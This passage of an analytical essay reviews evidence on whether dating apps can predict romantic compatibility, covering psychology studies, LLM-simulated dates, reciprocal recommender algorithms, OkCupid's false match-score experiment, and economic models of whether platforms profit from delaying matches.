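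A matchmaker could know people's individual characteristics before they meet, but little of the 21% those characteristics explained depends on the choice of partner. A person's own characteristics alone explained 19%, the partner's alone explained 5%, and the two sets together explained 21%. People bring their own characteristics to every relationship, so someone who is unhappy with life in general may well be less satisfied with any partner. Choosing a different partner changes only the partner's characteristics and how the two sets combine. If particular combinations mattered much, the model with both sets would have done clearly better than the model with only the person's own.

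The couples had chosen each other rather than being paired at random, which weakens this as an argument against matching by personality. Most pairs who would have been miserable together had never become couples, or had split up before researchers could recruit them. Height matters a great deal for getting into professional basketball, but it predicts much less well which professionals play best. Similarly, a partner's traits could matter when people choose among strangers, even though they matter little among couples who have already chosen. Joel and colleagues also measured these traits during the relationship, so an unhappy relationship may have caused some of the depression that appears to predict it.

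### Stated ideals in 43 countries

Most dating services also ask users what they are looking for. In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference-Matching*, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) tested whether people feel more strongly about partners who fit their own stated ideals. They asked 10,358 people in 43 countries how desirable they found each of 35 traits in a partner. Participants then rated a real person on the same traits and said how they felt about that person. Those in a relationship rated their partner, and single people rated whoever they would most like to be with.

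The more closely a partner's traits fit a person's ideals, the stronger that person's feelings, with a standardised effect of .37 (roughly, a correlation). Part of this effect reflects popularity, because nearly everyone wants someone kind, honest and funny, and nearly everyone is happier with such a person. When the researchers subtracted the average ideals and the average traits, leaving only what was distinctive about each person's wishes, the effect fell to .19. When they also took account of how well the partner fitted what people in general want, it fell to .11. On this strictest estimate, the fit with a person's own particular ideals accounts for about 1% of the variation in feelings.

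The effects of single traits were smaller still, averaging .04. Someone who says a sense of humour is very important is only slightly more drawn to funny people than someone who says it isn't. Religiousness had the largest effect, at .13, so asking about it makes some sense. Eastwick and colleagues calculate that a researcher would need about 4,500 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect of .04, so the speed-dating studies had little chance of finding one.

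People also misjudge what matters to them. "A good lover" ranked twelfth among the traits people said they wanted, but was most strongly linked to how they felt about an actual partner.

Even the .11 may overstate how well matchmakers can predict compatibility. Participants were describing someone they already knew and mostly liked, and people in love may see their ideals in whomever they are with. In a separate American sample, 189 people stated their ideals while single and had found a partner when the researchers asked again about three and a half months later. The distinctive fit between their earlier ideals and the new partner had an effect of .24, so ideals stated in advance have some connection with later feelings. But they also described the partner's traits after getting together, while an app must rely on what the partner wrote in a profile. Among the 687 people who stayed single,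 the fit had almost no connection (.01) with how they felt about the person they most wanted.

Eastwick and Finkel worked on the 2012 review and all three of these studies, so the evidence comes largely from one circle of researchers. This is less of a concern for the two larger projects, because the researchers registered their analyses in advance and dozens of other laboratories contributed data.

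### Simulated dates

A language model might predict compatibility better than cruder methods such as questionnaires and random forests, because it has learned a great deal about how people talk and flirt and could simulate a date before it happens. *Love First, Know Later* (Shang, Yan and Liu, 2025) tested this idea on records of four-minute dates among Columbia University students between 2002 and 2004. One language model turned each participant's questionnaire into a character sketch of 300 to 500 words. A second model played both characters, and an "observer" model read their conversation and rated how compatible they seemed.

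The researchers scored the ratings by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair who matched gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair who didn't. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Using only information from before the real date, the simulation scored 0.60. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method much older than language models, scored 0.61. On F1, which balances missed matches against false alarms, the simulation scored 0.67 and logistic regression 0.66, so acting out the date made almost no difference on either measure.

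Shang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, their predictions approach the best possible matching as the simulated people behave more like the real ones. This is reassuring only if a character sketch contains enough for the model to behave like the real person, which is the point in question.

In the second test, on 170 couples, logistic regression scored a perfect 1.00 and the simulation scored 0.92. But those couples were already married or divorced, and they answered questions about topics such as trust and conflict in their own marriage.

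A more elaborate system, tested on the Columbia data, was less accurate than a program that always predicts "no match" would be. In *CogniPair*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a "digital twin" of each of 551 participants, with separate modules for functions such as emotion, memory and planning, and sent the twins on simulated dates. They report that the twins predicted matches with 77.8% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for the best rival system. But in Fisman and Iyengar's *SpeedDating* (2004), the published version of the Columbia data, 6,998 of the 8,378 records are marked "no match", so always predicting "no match" would be right 83.5% of the time.

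Ye and colleagues use "match" both for two people choosing each other and for one person's yes or no, so the twins' 77.8% may refer to individual decisions, which are harder to guess than mutual matches. In *Using machine learning to predict romantic compatibility*, a blog analysis of about 2,500 of the same dates, men said yes 48% of the time and women 33%, so always guessing "no" would be right about 59% of the time. If the 77.8% does refer to individual decisions, the twins did clearly better than that.

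But the same analysis predicted men's decisions with 75% accuracy and women's with 76% using only how choosy and how popular each person was on the evening's other dates, so accuracy that high doesn't require knowledge of compatibility. (The twins didn't have this information, but a dating app has plenty of it because it records every like and skip.) For mutual matches, the method cut the error rate only from 15.5% to 14.3% and found 17% of the couples who matched.

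The same group's follow-up, *Cognibit* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses simulated conversations to narrow 200 candidates to five. On a five-point scale, five candidates picked at random scored 2.21, five picked by a simple formula for personality and interests scored 2.82, and five picked with the help of simulated conversations scored 3.08. Another language model produced these scores from made-up profiles, so the result shows that two language models' ratings of compatibility tend to match. In a two-week pilot with 20 real users, eight users had a total of 18 meetings in person, a third of which went badly. The researchers did not track the relationships afterwards.

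A later system may predict matches much better than these do. That would only be evidence that compatibility can be predicted if the system also predicted the variation in matches that remains after accounting for how choosy and how popular each person is.

Better language models have come out since most of this work was done, and they may well predict more from the same information. A model with good general knowledge of people could also identify a promising combination of traits that a statistical method would need data on thousands of couples to learn. But it can't recover information the questionnaire didn't record. If Ken likes Nao because of the way she teases him, and nothing in either profile hints at that, a better model will miss it too.

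Collecting richer data seems more promising than running more detailed simulations on the old data. Dating apps hold photos, messages and years of likes. They already use some of this to predict who will like whom back, which is a different and easier task than predicting compatibility.

### Not predicted so far, or not predictable

Psychologists may have failed because they asked the wrong questions, or asked the right ones of too few people. Or the compatibility particular to a pair may hardly exist until they meet, because it depends on things like a joke in the first minute or one of them being tired that evening. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel lean towards this last explanation, suggesting that attraction may be more like an earthquake than a chemical reaction. But their results fit all three explanations, since each would produce a score near zero.

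Nobody has yet shown that they can predict compatibility from what strangers report about themselves, although someone might eventually. The current lack of evidence is enough to reject a company's claim that its formula finds uniquely suitable partners, because the burden of proof is on the company.

How good would a prediction have to be to make much difference? Suppose the pair's own part is normally distributed, and a score correlates with it to some degree $\rho$. If a user meets only the person with the highest score out of 100 candidates, the expected pair effect is about $2.51\rho$ standard deviations, because 2.51 is the expected maximum of 100 draws. Compare this with meeting a few people chosen at random and keeping the favourite:

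| How the user chooses | Expected pair effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Meets one random candidate | 0 |
| Meets the top scorer of 100, $\rho = .05$ | 0.13 |
| Meets the top scorer of 100, $\rho = .2$ | 0.50 |
| Meets three random candidates, keeps the favourite | 0.85 |
| Meets the top scorer of 100, $\rho = .5$ | 1.25 |
| Meets ten random candidates, keeps the favourite | 1.54 |

The software's predictions would need a correlation of about .34 with actual compatibility for one suggestion to do as well as three random dates. This calculation favours dating, because it assumes that people can tell after one meeting how well they suit each other and that the person they like best likes them back. A weak prediction would still be useful, since getting it takes no effort from the user, while going on three dates takes three evenings. But on present evidence, an app that gets its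 users to meet more people probably helps them more than one that tries to predict whom they will love.

A large study could settle whether first attraction is predictable from the data that apps now hold. Researchers would recruit several thousand single people of different ages and backgrounds and record everything an app could know about them, including photos, messages and past likes. They would publish their predictions before sending each person on about ten dates, chosen without regard to those predictions. They would then subtract the effects of how choosy and how popular each person turned out to be, and compare the remaining attraction with the predictions. This comparison would include only people whose results were not used to build the model.

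With 10,000 dates, researchers could measure the correlation to within about .02, though the estimate would be somewhat less precise because the same people appear in several dates. A result near zero would rule out useful predictions by those models from those data, but someone could always propose a new kind of data.

Long-term compatibility is harder to study. By Hinge's old figures, about 6% of dates led to a relationship, so a study of 1,000 couples would need roughly 17,000 dates, and probably more if the researchers paired people at random. Researchers who observe each person in only one relationship also can't distinguish someone who has found the right partner from someone who would be content with almost anybody. Joel and colleagues point out that researchers would have to follow the same people through several relationships to tell the difference. At the time of writing, they knew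 of no study that had measured people before they met and followed them until they were an established couple.

A dating company could get a practical answer sooner with a randomised trial. Half its users would see candidates in order of predicted compatibility, and the other half would see equally popular candidates in random order. Two years later, the company would ask everyone, including those who had deleted the app, whether they were with someone and how happy they were. Easily contented people would be about equally common in both groups, so any clear difference would be due to the ranking. A company that sells compatibility matching already has the customers it needs for this trial and a strong incentive to publish a good result.

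## What the systems can predict, and what a displayed match score does

Most dating companies predict whether two users will like each other's profiles, and they can do this well. But nobody has shown that profiles can predict how well two strangers would suit each other.

### Predicting a like

Çeldir (2023), in *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems*, analysed 15 months of records from a South Korean dating platform with about 199,000 active men and 40,000 active women. (The journal version is *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms* (Celdir, Cho and Hwang, 2024).) Every day the platform sent each user two "cards", each with a photo and a few facts about another user. The recipient could open a card to see the full profile and then send a message, which the other person could accept or ignore.

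Çeldir trained a random forest on 70% of these decisions and tested it on the other 30%. The model used people's profiles and collaborative filtering, which assumes that users who liked the same people in the past will keep liking the same people. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Decision | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Open a card | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Send a message after opening it | 0.90 | 0.83 |
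| Accept a message | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Simulated dates based on questionnaires scored only 0.60 at predicting matches between speed-daters. The Korean model did better largely because it had records of people's past behaviour. Those records alone gave scores between 0.70 and 0.90, and adding the profiles raised scores by at most 0.06.

As with the speed-daters, much of this accuracy may come from knowing how choosy and how popular people are, so it isn't evidence that the model can detect compatibility. A company that only wants likes doesn't need to distinguish compatibility from choosiness and popularity.

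### From two predictions to one list

A reciprocal recommender needs two predictions for each pair, and its engineers have to combine them into one score. *Matching Theory-based Recommender Systems in Online Dating* (2022) lists seven ways of doing this and notes that researchers have compared them relatively little. The choice can decide who comes top. In this invented example, a man could see any of three women:

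| | He likes her | She likes him back | Average | Product | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 0.95 | 0.10 | **0.525** | 0.095 | 0.18 |
| Rin | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.475 | **0.175** | 0.37 |
| Saki | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | **0.40** |

The average ranks Hana first, though she would almost certainly turn him down. The product, which CoupLink uses, ranks Rin first. If the two decisions are independent, the product is the probability of a mutual like, so it suits a company that wants as many matches as possible. The harmonic mean of $p$ and $q$ is $2pq/(p+q)$, which stays close to the smaller of the two numbers and so favours pairs who are about equally interested. *Reciprocal Recommendation System for Online Dating* (2015) ranks candidates this way. Here the harmonic mean ranks Saki first. The man is slightly less likely to match with her than with Rin, but he would have a 24%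 chance of sending Saki a like that she doesn't return, compared with 53% for Rin.

Ranking the women separately for each man works badly when many men get the same woman at the top, because she won't look at everyone who likes her. *Fair Reciprocal Recommendation in Matching Markets* (2024) models this by giving each place in a list a probability that the user looks at it. Suppose an app can show Ken and Sho one woman each, and both men will like whomever they see. Mika would like Ken back with probability 0.30 and Sho with probability 0.28. Nao would like Ken back with probability 0.20 and Sho with probability 0.10. Each woman always looks at the first man in her list but at the second only 30% of the time.

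| What the app does | Ken's chance of a match | Sho's chance | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows Mika to both, with Ken first in her list | 0.30 | 0.084 | 0.384 |
| Shows Mika to Ken and Nao to Sho | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Shows Nao to Ken and Mika to Sho | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The arrangement with the most matches cuts Ken's chance by a third. So even an app that really does maximise matches won't give every user the best chance, because the company is also working for Sho.

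### A field experiment in Texas

Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022), in *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*, tested a method of this kind on an American dating app with about 800,000 active users. The app usually showed each user three profiles a day. Its managers wanted as many matches as possible, but its algorithm favoured profiles that would get likes. The researchers' version gave more weight to whether the other person would like the user back. It also considered how often each person logged in and how many matches they had recently had.

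Recent matches make people pickier. Rios and colleagues measured this using a change in May 2019, when the app began showing users people who had liked them but hadn't logged in for more than 45 days. The change gave some users extra matches for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour. Each extra match made them at least 3% less likely to like the next profile.

The researchers tested the new algorithm by comparing whole cities rather than splitting the users within one, because changing one person's list also changes who hears from that person. For a week in August 2020, Houston, chosen at random from three Texas markets, used the new algorithm while the other two kept the old one.

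| | Likes, week before | Likes, test week | Matches, week before | Matches, test week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston (new algorithm) | 11,083 | 10,091 | 704 | 890 |
| Austin | 11,440 | 11,243 | 901 | 836 |
| Dallas–Fort Worth | 15,067 | 14,796 | 1,113 | 1,168 |

After adjusting for changes in the other two cities, Rios and colleagues estimated a gain of 27 matches a day, or about 27%, even though the company's rules let the algorithm choose only 38% of the profiles. Three cities is a small sample, and Houston might have had an unusual week. But Houston's improvement was more than double that of any other sizeable market, and a second experiment, in Austin, also produced a gain.

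Likes in Houston fell by 9% in the same week, so a manager who judged the new algorithm by that measure of engagement would have scrapped it.

Nearly all the matches came from showing users somebody who had already liked them. The gain seems to have come from new likes rather than a stock of old ones, because likes from before the test week led to 403 matches, compared with 415 from the equivalent older likes a week earlier. However, the algorithm also showed people their new likes sooner, so some of those matches might have happened later anyway, and a one-week test can't distinguish them from additional matches.

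In simulations, the algorithm sometimes held back people who had already liked a user if that user had just had several matches. It saved these likely matches for when the user would be less picky, in order to get more matches in total. From the outside, this would look much like an app dragging out the search to keep its customers.

### Who gains when an app favours popular users

On the Korean platform, users rated each other's attractiveness from 1 to 5. Çeldir found that people whose average rating was one point higher appeared on 64% more cards, after allowing for sex, age and several other characteristics. To see what this kind of favouritism does, Çeldir simulated 15 months of recommendations under three rankings. The platform earned money when users opened cards and sent messages, so the revenue ranking maximised those. These are the results when the platform showed women to men:

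| Ranking | Share of popular women on the cards | Messages men sent | Messages women accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises revenue | 69% | 561,000 | 81,000 |
| Maximises matches | 52% | 454,000 | 112,000 |
| Random | 45% | 243,000 | 36,000 |

The revenue ranking produced 24% more messages than the match ranking, but the match ranking produced 38% more matches. In the platform's real data, popular women accepted 7.8% of the messages they received, while other women accepted 13%. Men still wrote to the popular women, and the platform earned money from messages the women did not accept.

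When the platform showed men to women, this conflict almost disappeared. Popular men were only slightly pickier than other men, so both rankings put popular men on about two thirds of the cards, and the numbers of matches differed by less than 2%.

Because the random ranking did so badly, Çeldir concludes that some bias towards popular users can increase both revenue and matches. But a random ranking removes that bias and also ignores everything the platform knows about individual tastes. A fairer comparison would keep the predictions and limit popular women to 45% of the cards. That might reduce matches only slightly, since the match ranking gave them only 52%. The simulated gains are also probably too large, because the same model ranked the candidates and generated their responses, so its predictions were guaranteed to be accurate.

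### OkCupid's false match scores

An app can also influence users by telling them how well they match the people it shows. OkCupid, for example, has displayed a match percentage for each pair. Malysz (2016) explains in *OKCupid* how the site calculated it. Users answered questions, said how they wanted a partner to answer, and gave each question a weight, from 0 for "irrelevant" to 250 for "mandatory". For each person, the site calculated the share of possible points that the other's answers earned, then took the geometric mean of the two shares. If her answers earned 80% of his points and his earned 45% of hers, they were a 60% match, because $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.45} = 0.60$. The site showed a lower figure if the two had answered few of the same questions.

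OkCupid's co-founder Christian Rudder described testing this score in a blog post, *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014). The percentage correlated with the length of conversations and with whether people exchanged contact details, but Rudder's team suspected that it might work only because the site told people it did. To test this, they told pairs who were a 30% match that they were a 90% match. Malysz reports that the chance of a first message was 16.9% for these pairs, compared with 14.2% for pairs who saw the true figure.

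The team then tried the reverse, telling good matches that they were bad ones. According to Wade (2014), in *Does Homogamy Matter*, the full experiment used pairs with true scores of 30%, 60% and 90% and showed them random scores that were wrong two thirds of the time. Rudder's team counted how often a first message led to an exchange of at least four, which was OkCupid's threshold for a real conversation. Afterwards the company told users their correct scores. MediaPost, a trade publication, reported the results for the highest and lowest scores:

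| | Told 30% | Told 90% |
|---|---|---|
| **True match 30%** | 10% | 17% |
| **True match 90%** | 16% | 20% |

Telling badly matched pairs that they were good matches raised the share of first messages that led to conversations by 7 percentage points. Among pairs shown a 30% match score, the share was 6 points higher for those who were actually good matches than for those who were bad ones. Rudder concluded that if you can have only one, the "mere myth of compatibility" works as well as the truth. For bad matches, the false score also led people to send more first messages, so the overall chance of a conversation roughly doubled, from 1.4% to 2.9%.

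Users could have seen that the score was wrong by reading each other's profiles and answers, but many probably didn't. In another experiment in the same post, OkCupid hid the text of some profiles half the time and found that the text accounted for less than 10% of how people rated each other. Still, users did not always follow the score. Among bad matches told they were a 90% match, 83% of first messages failed to become a conversation.

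OkCupid's formula also seems to have had some predictive value, since good matches talked more than bad ones when both were shown the same score. The questionnaires in the speed-dating studies had no such success, perhaps because undergraduates are more alike than OkCupid's users. High scores may also have reflected easy-going answers from people who would get on with nearly anyone, rather than compatibility between two particular people.

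Rudder gave no sample sizes. By the usual standards, a study would need about 370 first messages in each group to reliably detect a difference between 10% and 17%, and about 1,400 to detect one between 16% and 20%. Without the sample sizes, we can't tell whether the one-point gap between bad matches who were told they were good and good matches who were told they were bad is real.

The larger weakness is the outcome measured, an exchange of four messages, which two people can complete in ten minutes without ever meeting. They may also keep talking only because of the score. One user commented under Rudder's post that she had spent two hours talking to dates who bored her, hoping things would improve because the site rated them above 90%.

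If a company judges its matching system by labeling the best suggestions and counting how many become conversations, it is partly measuring the effect of the label. A fair trial of a compatibility ranking would have to show both groups of users the same label, or none.

### Believing in the algorithm

Suggestion may also affect the date itself. Sharabi (2021) surveyed online daters before and after a first date and found that those who believed more strongly in compatibility matching reported better dates, and that this belief mattered more than whether the algorithm worked.

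Unlike OkCupid, Sharabi didn't manipulate what people believed. Hopeful people may both trust algorithms and enjoy their dates, without one causing the other. But OkCupid's results make it plausible that the belief itself has an effect, which could help some couples. A shy pair who think a computer has chosen them for each other may get through an awkward first half hour that would otherwise have ended the evening. The effect may not last beyond the first date.

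### How far users rely on the selection

The first premise of the argument for harm was that users rely on the system's selection. They clearly rely on it for whom they see, though less for what they think of those people. The Texas experiments show that a different selection produces noticeably more matches from the same people. Reliance on the app for whom to see has little to do with trust, because a Hinge user who thinks the algorithm is bad still can't search for anyone else. The premise is therefore strong for people who meet partners only through such an app and weak for those with other ways to meet.

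Accurate predictions of who will like whom can help users even if they don't predict compatibility. More mutual likes should lead to more first dates for the same effort, and a few extra dates are probably worth more than a weak compatibility score.

But a like is mostly a reaction to photos, and looks may matter much less in person. OkCupid once ran a blind-date app, and Rudder found that people who went on the dates enjoyed them about equally however good-looking their partner was. On the main site, the same women judged men by their looks as much as everyone else did, so unusual indifference to looks doesn't seem to explain the result. The finding is about first dates, though, and looks may count for more later on. Still, an app that ranks people by predicted likes probably hides many whom the user would have enjoyed meeting. The user may lose little if the people the app does show are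 just as good company, but people who don't photograph well lose the most.

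## Whether a platform gains by keeping users single

When two people on a dating app become a couple, the company loses two customers but may gain some of their friends. Whether it profits from the match depends on how much users pay, how soon the two would have quit the app anyway, and how much new business a happy couple brings in.

### What a success has to be worth

The following calculation is an invented illustration, not any company's accounts. A user pays $f$ a month. Each month she has a probability $h$ of finding a partner and leaving, and a probability $d$ of giving up and leaving. She therefore stays for $1/(h+d)$ months on average, and the chance that she leaves with a partner is $h/(h+d)$. If each success brings the company $R$ in new business, the expected revenue from her is

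$$V = \frac{f + Rh}{h + d}, \qquad \frac{dV}{dh} = \frac{Rd - f}{(h+d)^2}$$

A better app raises $h$, which by the second formula raises revenue only if $R$ is greater than $f/d$. The company would collect $f/d$ from someone who never found a partner and paid until she gave up. This comes to $200 if the fee is $20 a month, close to what paying users spend according to Planet Money, and she has a 10% chance of giving up each month.

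| Value of a success ($R$) | Revenue per user if $h = 0.05$ | Revenue per user if $h = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $133 | $100 |
| $200 | $200 | $200 |
| $300 | $233 | $250 |

Without referrals, doubling users' chances of finding a partner cuts the company's revenue by a quarter. If each success brings in $300 through referrals, the same change raises revenue by 7%.

Now suppose that the new business consists of $n$ people who join because of each successful user, and that each of them is worth as much as she was. Then $R = nV$, and solving for $V$ gives

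$$V = \frac{f}{d + (1-n)h}$$

This rises with $h$ only if $n$ is greater than 1, whatever the fee and however quickly people give up. So each couple has to bring in more than two people who wouldn't otherwise have joined.

The formula uses a fixed fee, but people may pay more for an app that works. Even with no referrals, the company could double $h$ and break even if it could raise the fee from $20 to about $27. The formula also uses a fixed rate $d$ of quitting in despair, though people who get nowhere give up sooner. If doubling $h$ also halved $d$, from 0.10 to 0.05, revenue would not change.

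Good evidence supports the link with despair. On the Japanese platform that Kishimoto and colleagues studied, users with few matches were much more likely to leave the following month, and the first few matches accounted for most of the difference. Job sites face the same problem. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes an experiment on one, Wantedly Visit, that tested recommendations meant to reduce the number of users with so few matches that they are likely to leave.

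A company therefore has a strong reason to make sure nearly everyone gets some matches. But matches lower $d$ and raise $h$ only if they lead to relationships. An app that supplied many pleasant matches but few partners, with $d = 0.05$ and $h = 0.02$, would earn $286 per user without any referrals, more than any entry in the table.

### Recommending the wrong people

The formula assumes only that users pay until they leave. Economists have built models in which users also decide whether to join, whom to accept and when to stop. These models show when a company would profit from stalling users, but only evidence about real companies, such as lawsuits and the companies' own accounts, can show whether any company does so.

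Gieselmann (2024), in *(Mis-)Matchmaker*, analyses a platform that has no competitors and knows exactly how desirable each user is. In the simplest version, everyone is either a "high" or a "low" type, and all users agree on who is which. In each round, a user pays a fee or sees some ads, and the platform recommends one person. If both accept, they leave as a couple. Otherwise, they stay on the platform. Each partner in a couple gets a value equal to the product of their two types. If high is 1 and low is ½, each member of a high couple gets 1, each member of a mixed couple gets 0.5, and each member of a low couple gets 0.25. For two high and two low people, the total value is higher if like pairs with like (2.5) than if they mix (2).

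If the platform recommended like to like, everyone would accept the first person they saw and pay only once, so it recommends mismatches. Suppose that three high users join for every eight low ones, as in one of Gieselmann's examples, and that each round costs 0.1. A high user gains 0.5 by waiting for another high user instead of settling for a low one, so she will pay up to 0.5 to wait. The platform can show her a high user in as few as one round out of five. A low user will pay up to 0.25 in all, so the platform can show him another low user in as few as two rounds out of five. In the other three it shows him high users, who turn him down, and these meetings also keep the high users waiting.

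The table compares this with two honest alternatives, ignoring the small chance that a user drops out along the way.

| What the platform does | High users wait, and pay in total | Low users wait, and pay in total | Revenue from 3 high and 8 low users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs like with like for 0.1 a round | 1 round, 0.1 | 1 round, 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Recommends mismatches for 0.1 a round | 5 rounds, 0.5 | 2.5 rounds, 0.25 | 3.5 |
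| Pairs like with like, with a personal joining fee | 1 round, 1 | 1 round, 0.25 | 5 |

At the same fee per round, stalling more than triples revenue. The couples who eventually leave are the same in all three rows, so users lose money and time but get the same sort of partner. That changes if the market is more balanced. With the same values, the platform earns more by letting some high users settle for low partners when the ratio of high to low users is between 3 to 8 and about 1.6 to 1.

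The platform can do this only because it can tell its users apart. A platform with no data would have to recommend people at random, and Gieselmann proves that this is almost never the most profitable choice. Better data allows this platform to work out how long each user will put up with bad recommendations, though a well-meaning company could use it to match people faster.

The users in the model know how the platform chooses and stay because searching there is still better than being alone. This makes the result more worrying in one way, since telling users how the ranking works wouldn't help them if they had nowhere else to go.

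### A platform that pairs like with like

Wittbrodt (2026), in *Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. This model also has a single platform and high and low users, and couples' total benefit is greatest when high users pair with high users and low with low. But the most profitable platform never recommends a mismatch, and every meeting on it produces a couple. This holds even if the platform collects fees only from people who are still unmatched, which seems to give it the strongest incentive to delay matches.

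The platform in this model can't see which users are high and which are low, so it offers two plans, each with its own fee and its own mix of people to meet. It has to stop high users from buying the cheap plan. An airline with this problem makes economy class uncomfortable so that business travellers won't use it. A dating platform can't do the same by filling its cheap plan with mismatches, because a mismatch for a low user is a meeting with a high user. High users value those meetings most, so the cheap plan would tempt them more. Mismatches would also make the expensive plan worse, since each one gives a high user a meeting with a low user. They therefore reduce what the service is worth and force the platform to charge high users less.

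Several assumptions differ between the two models, and most of them turn out not to explain the disagreement.

One difference between Wittbrodt's and Gieselmann's models is whether partners can compensate each other. Wittbrodt assumes that they bargain over what they produce together, as a firm and a worker do over wages, while in Gieselmann's main model each partner keeps their own benefit from the match. But Gieselmann reports that bargaining would leave the results much the same, and Wittbrodt reports that the model extends easily to couples who can't bargain.

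Another is what the platform knows. It needs to know users' types to stall them as precisely as in the table, but that knowledge doesn't by itself give it a reason to stall. If Wittbrodt's platform also knew its users' types, it could charge each user the full value of the service, and it would still pair like with like because that maximizes total value.

Wittbrodt also assumes that low users always accept each other, and the result depends on this. If they hold out for high partners instead, they stay single longer, so high users find more people available when they look. Mismatches can then raise the platform's revenue, and sometimes the total value of all the couples. Holding out doesn't explain why stalling is profitable in the table, because the low users there accept each other whenever they meet.

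Whether stalling is profitable depends mainly on how freely the platform can set its fees. In the table, personal joining fees earn more than stalling does, and Gieselmann proves that pairing like with like is the most profitable policy if the platform can charge each type the full value of a match. When it can't, stalling is profitable because someone who would pay 0.5 for a partner but faces a fee of 0.1 can be made to pay the fee five times. Gieselmann points out that Apple caps a single in-app purchase at $999.99, while traditional matchmakers charge more than ten times as much.

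Whether the platform gains also depends on what users lose by waiting. In the simple version of Gieselmann's model, they lose only the fees, so five small payments are as good as one large one. In Wittbrodt's model, they also lose time they could have spent with a partner. The longer the platform keeps them waiting, the less they will pay, so it earns more by matching them quickly and charging more for each month of searching.

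Most dating apps seem closer to Gieselmann's assumptions. They charge modest monthly prices, most of their users pay nothing, and nobody pays close to what a spouse is worth. But they are moving somewhat towards menus of plans, with tiers such as Grindr's at $120. In Wittbrodt's model, a platform with such a menu may deliberately slow the cheap plan if it can also control how often people meet someone, and if high and low users turn each other down. It does this to get high users to buy the expensive plan, not to collect more months of fees. People often complain that apps limit their free versions for the same reason.

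A platform that pairs like with like can still treat its users badly. In the last row of the table, users meet the right person at once but give up the match's full value to them. High users keep half the value of their match when the platform stalls them and nothing when it doesn't. Wittbrodt's platform similarly leaves low users with no gain from joining, and sometimes it excludes them. If half of all users are high, it turns low users away when the value of a low couple, as a fraction of the value of a mixed one, falls below a threshold that lies between a half and two thirds.

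Both models also assume that desirable people gain more than others do from a desirable partner. Psychologists who analyse speed-dating assume instead that the effects of choosiness, popularity and compatibility add together. If so, pairing people by popularity would not change the total gain across couples, and a mismatch in rank would waste people's time without making couples worse off overall.

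### Faster search but not better matches

*Search, Matching, and Online Platforms* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2024) models compatibility between two particular people, with nobody more desirable than anybody else. Each person's tastes are a point on a circle, and two people suit each other better the closer their points are. The platform can tell only whether two people are within a certain distance of each other, and it introduces those who are. The couple then leave the platform and gradually find out how well they suit each other. If they are too far apart, they separate, and each pays a fee to return to the platform.

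New users join free, so all the platform's revenue comes from people whose relationships failed. If a match lasts with probability $\gamma$, a user has on average $1/\gamma - 1$ failed relationships and pays a fee after each. With an invented fee of $60, the platform earns $180 per user if a quarter of its matches last and $60 if half do.

Antler and colleagues compare two ways of improving the service. If the platform introduces people faster, being single is less of a hardship, so people leave mediocre relationships more readily and the platform earns more. If it gets better at judging compatibility, more of its couples stay together and it earns less. Both improvements make users better off. A profit-seeking platform will therefore invest in speed, though less than would be best for users. It has no reason to learn more about compatibility, or even to use everything it already knows.

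Dating apps are good at quickly finding users somebody to talk to, but not at predicting who will be happy together. A lack of incentive may be part of the reason, since a platform loses customers when they pair up. It can't be the whole explanation, because psychologists have no customers to lose and haven't managed to predict compatibility either. The lack of incentive may explain why the companies with the best data haven't published a proper trial of their matching.

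The model depends on people returning to the same platform, but someone whose relationship failed might reasonably blame the app and try another. *Matchmaker competition and technology provision* (Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan, 2018) models both a single matchmaker and competing ones. It finds that a matchmaker with more power over prices may offer worse technology if customers value the service highly, because it loses more revenue when a satisfied customer leaves. Competition weakens this effect by keeping fees low and forcing companies to improve.

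But competition gives matchmakers less reason to improve their service for patient customers than for people like the man in Tokyo who wants to marry soon, because patient customers will put up with a cheaper, less effective service. An app that matches people precisely also keeps losing members, which makes it less attractive to users who want an app with many people on it.

Wu and Padmanabhan also describe a firm that acted on such an incentive in *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?*, an article in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge. A senior recruiting executive complained that his firm's technology was satisfying clients faster than the sales team could replace them, and the firm then tried out less effective technology. This is a second-hand story about an unnamed company in another industry, but it shows that managers can notice the problem and think of this solution.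 Wu and Padmanabhan add that they aren't accusing matchmakers of deliberately providing a poor service.

### When a short list helps

People may have good reason to pay for a dating app that shows them only a few profiles a day, so a short list doesn't necessarily mean the app is stalling. *Competing by Restricting Choice* (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yıldırım, 2017) tries to explain why eHarmony, which let members see and contact only a limited number of people, could charge about 25% more than Match.com, which let members see everyone.

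When an app shows everybody more people, each user can choose a better favourite, but that favourite also has more people to choose from. A simplified version of the model shows how strong the second effect can be. Suppose all the men and women see the same number of people and like each of them to a random degree between 0 and 1. Each person makes one offer, and a couple forms only when two people choose each other. If everyone sees one person and would take anybody over being single, everyone ends up in a couple and gets 0.5 on average. If everyone sees ten people, their favourites are worth 0.91 on average, but only one offer in ten succeeds, so the average person gets 0.09.

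People who are happy on their own have less to lose from rejection. If everyone on the app values being single at 0.8 on the same scale, they do best when each of them sees seven people. Those who most want a partner therefore gain most from a short list, and Halaburda and colleagues show that they will pay extra for it. They also do better among others who dislike being single, because those people are more likely to say yes.

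Limiting everyone to one offer exaggerates the effect, since app users can like dozens of people. But their attention is similarly limited, and a woman with 200 unread likes won't consider each one carefully. The model also shows that eHarmony could have charged more without a better algorithm.

A short list is therefore poor evidence of stalling. It would be more telling to know whom the app leaves off it.

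### An algorithm that learned to keep people coming back

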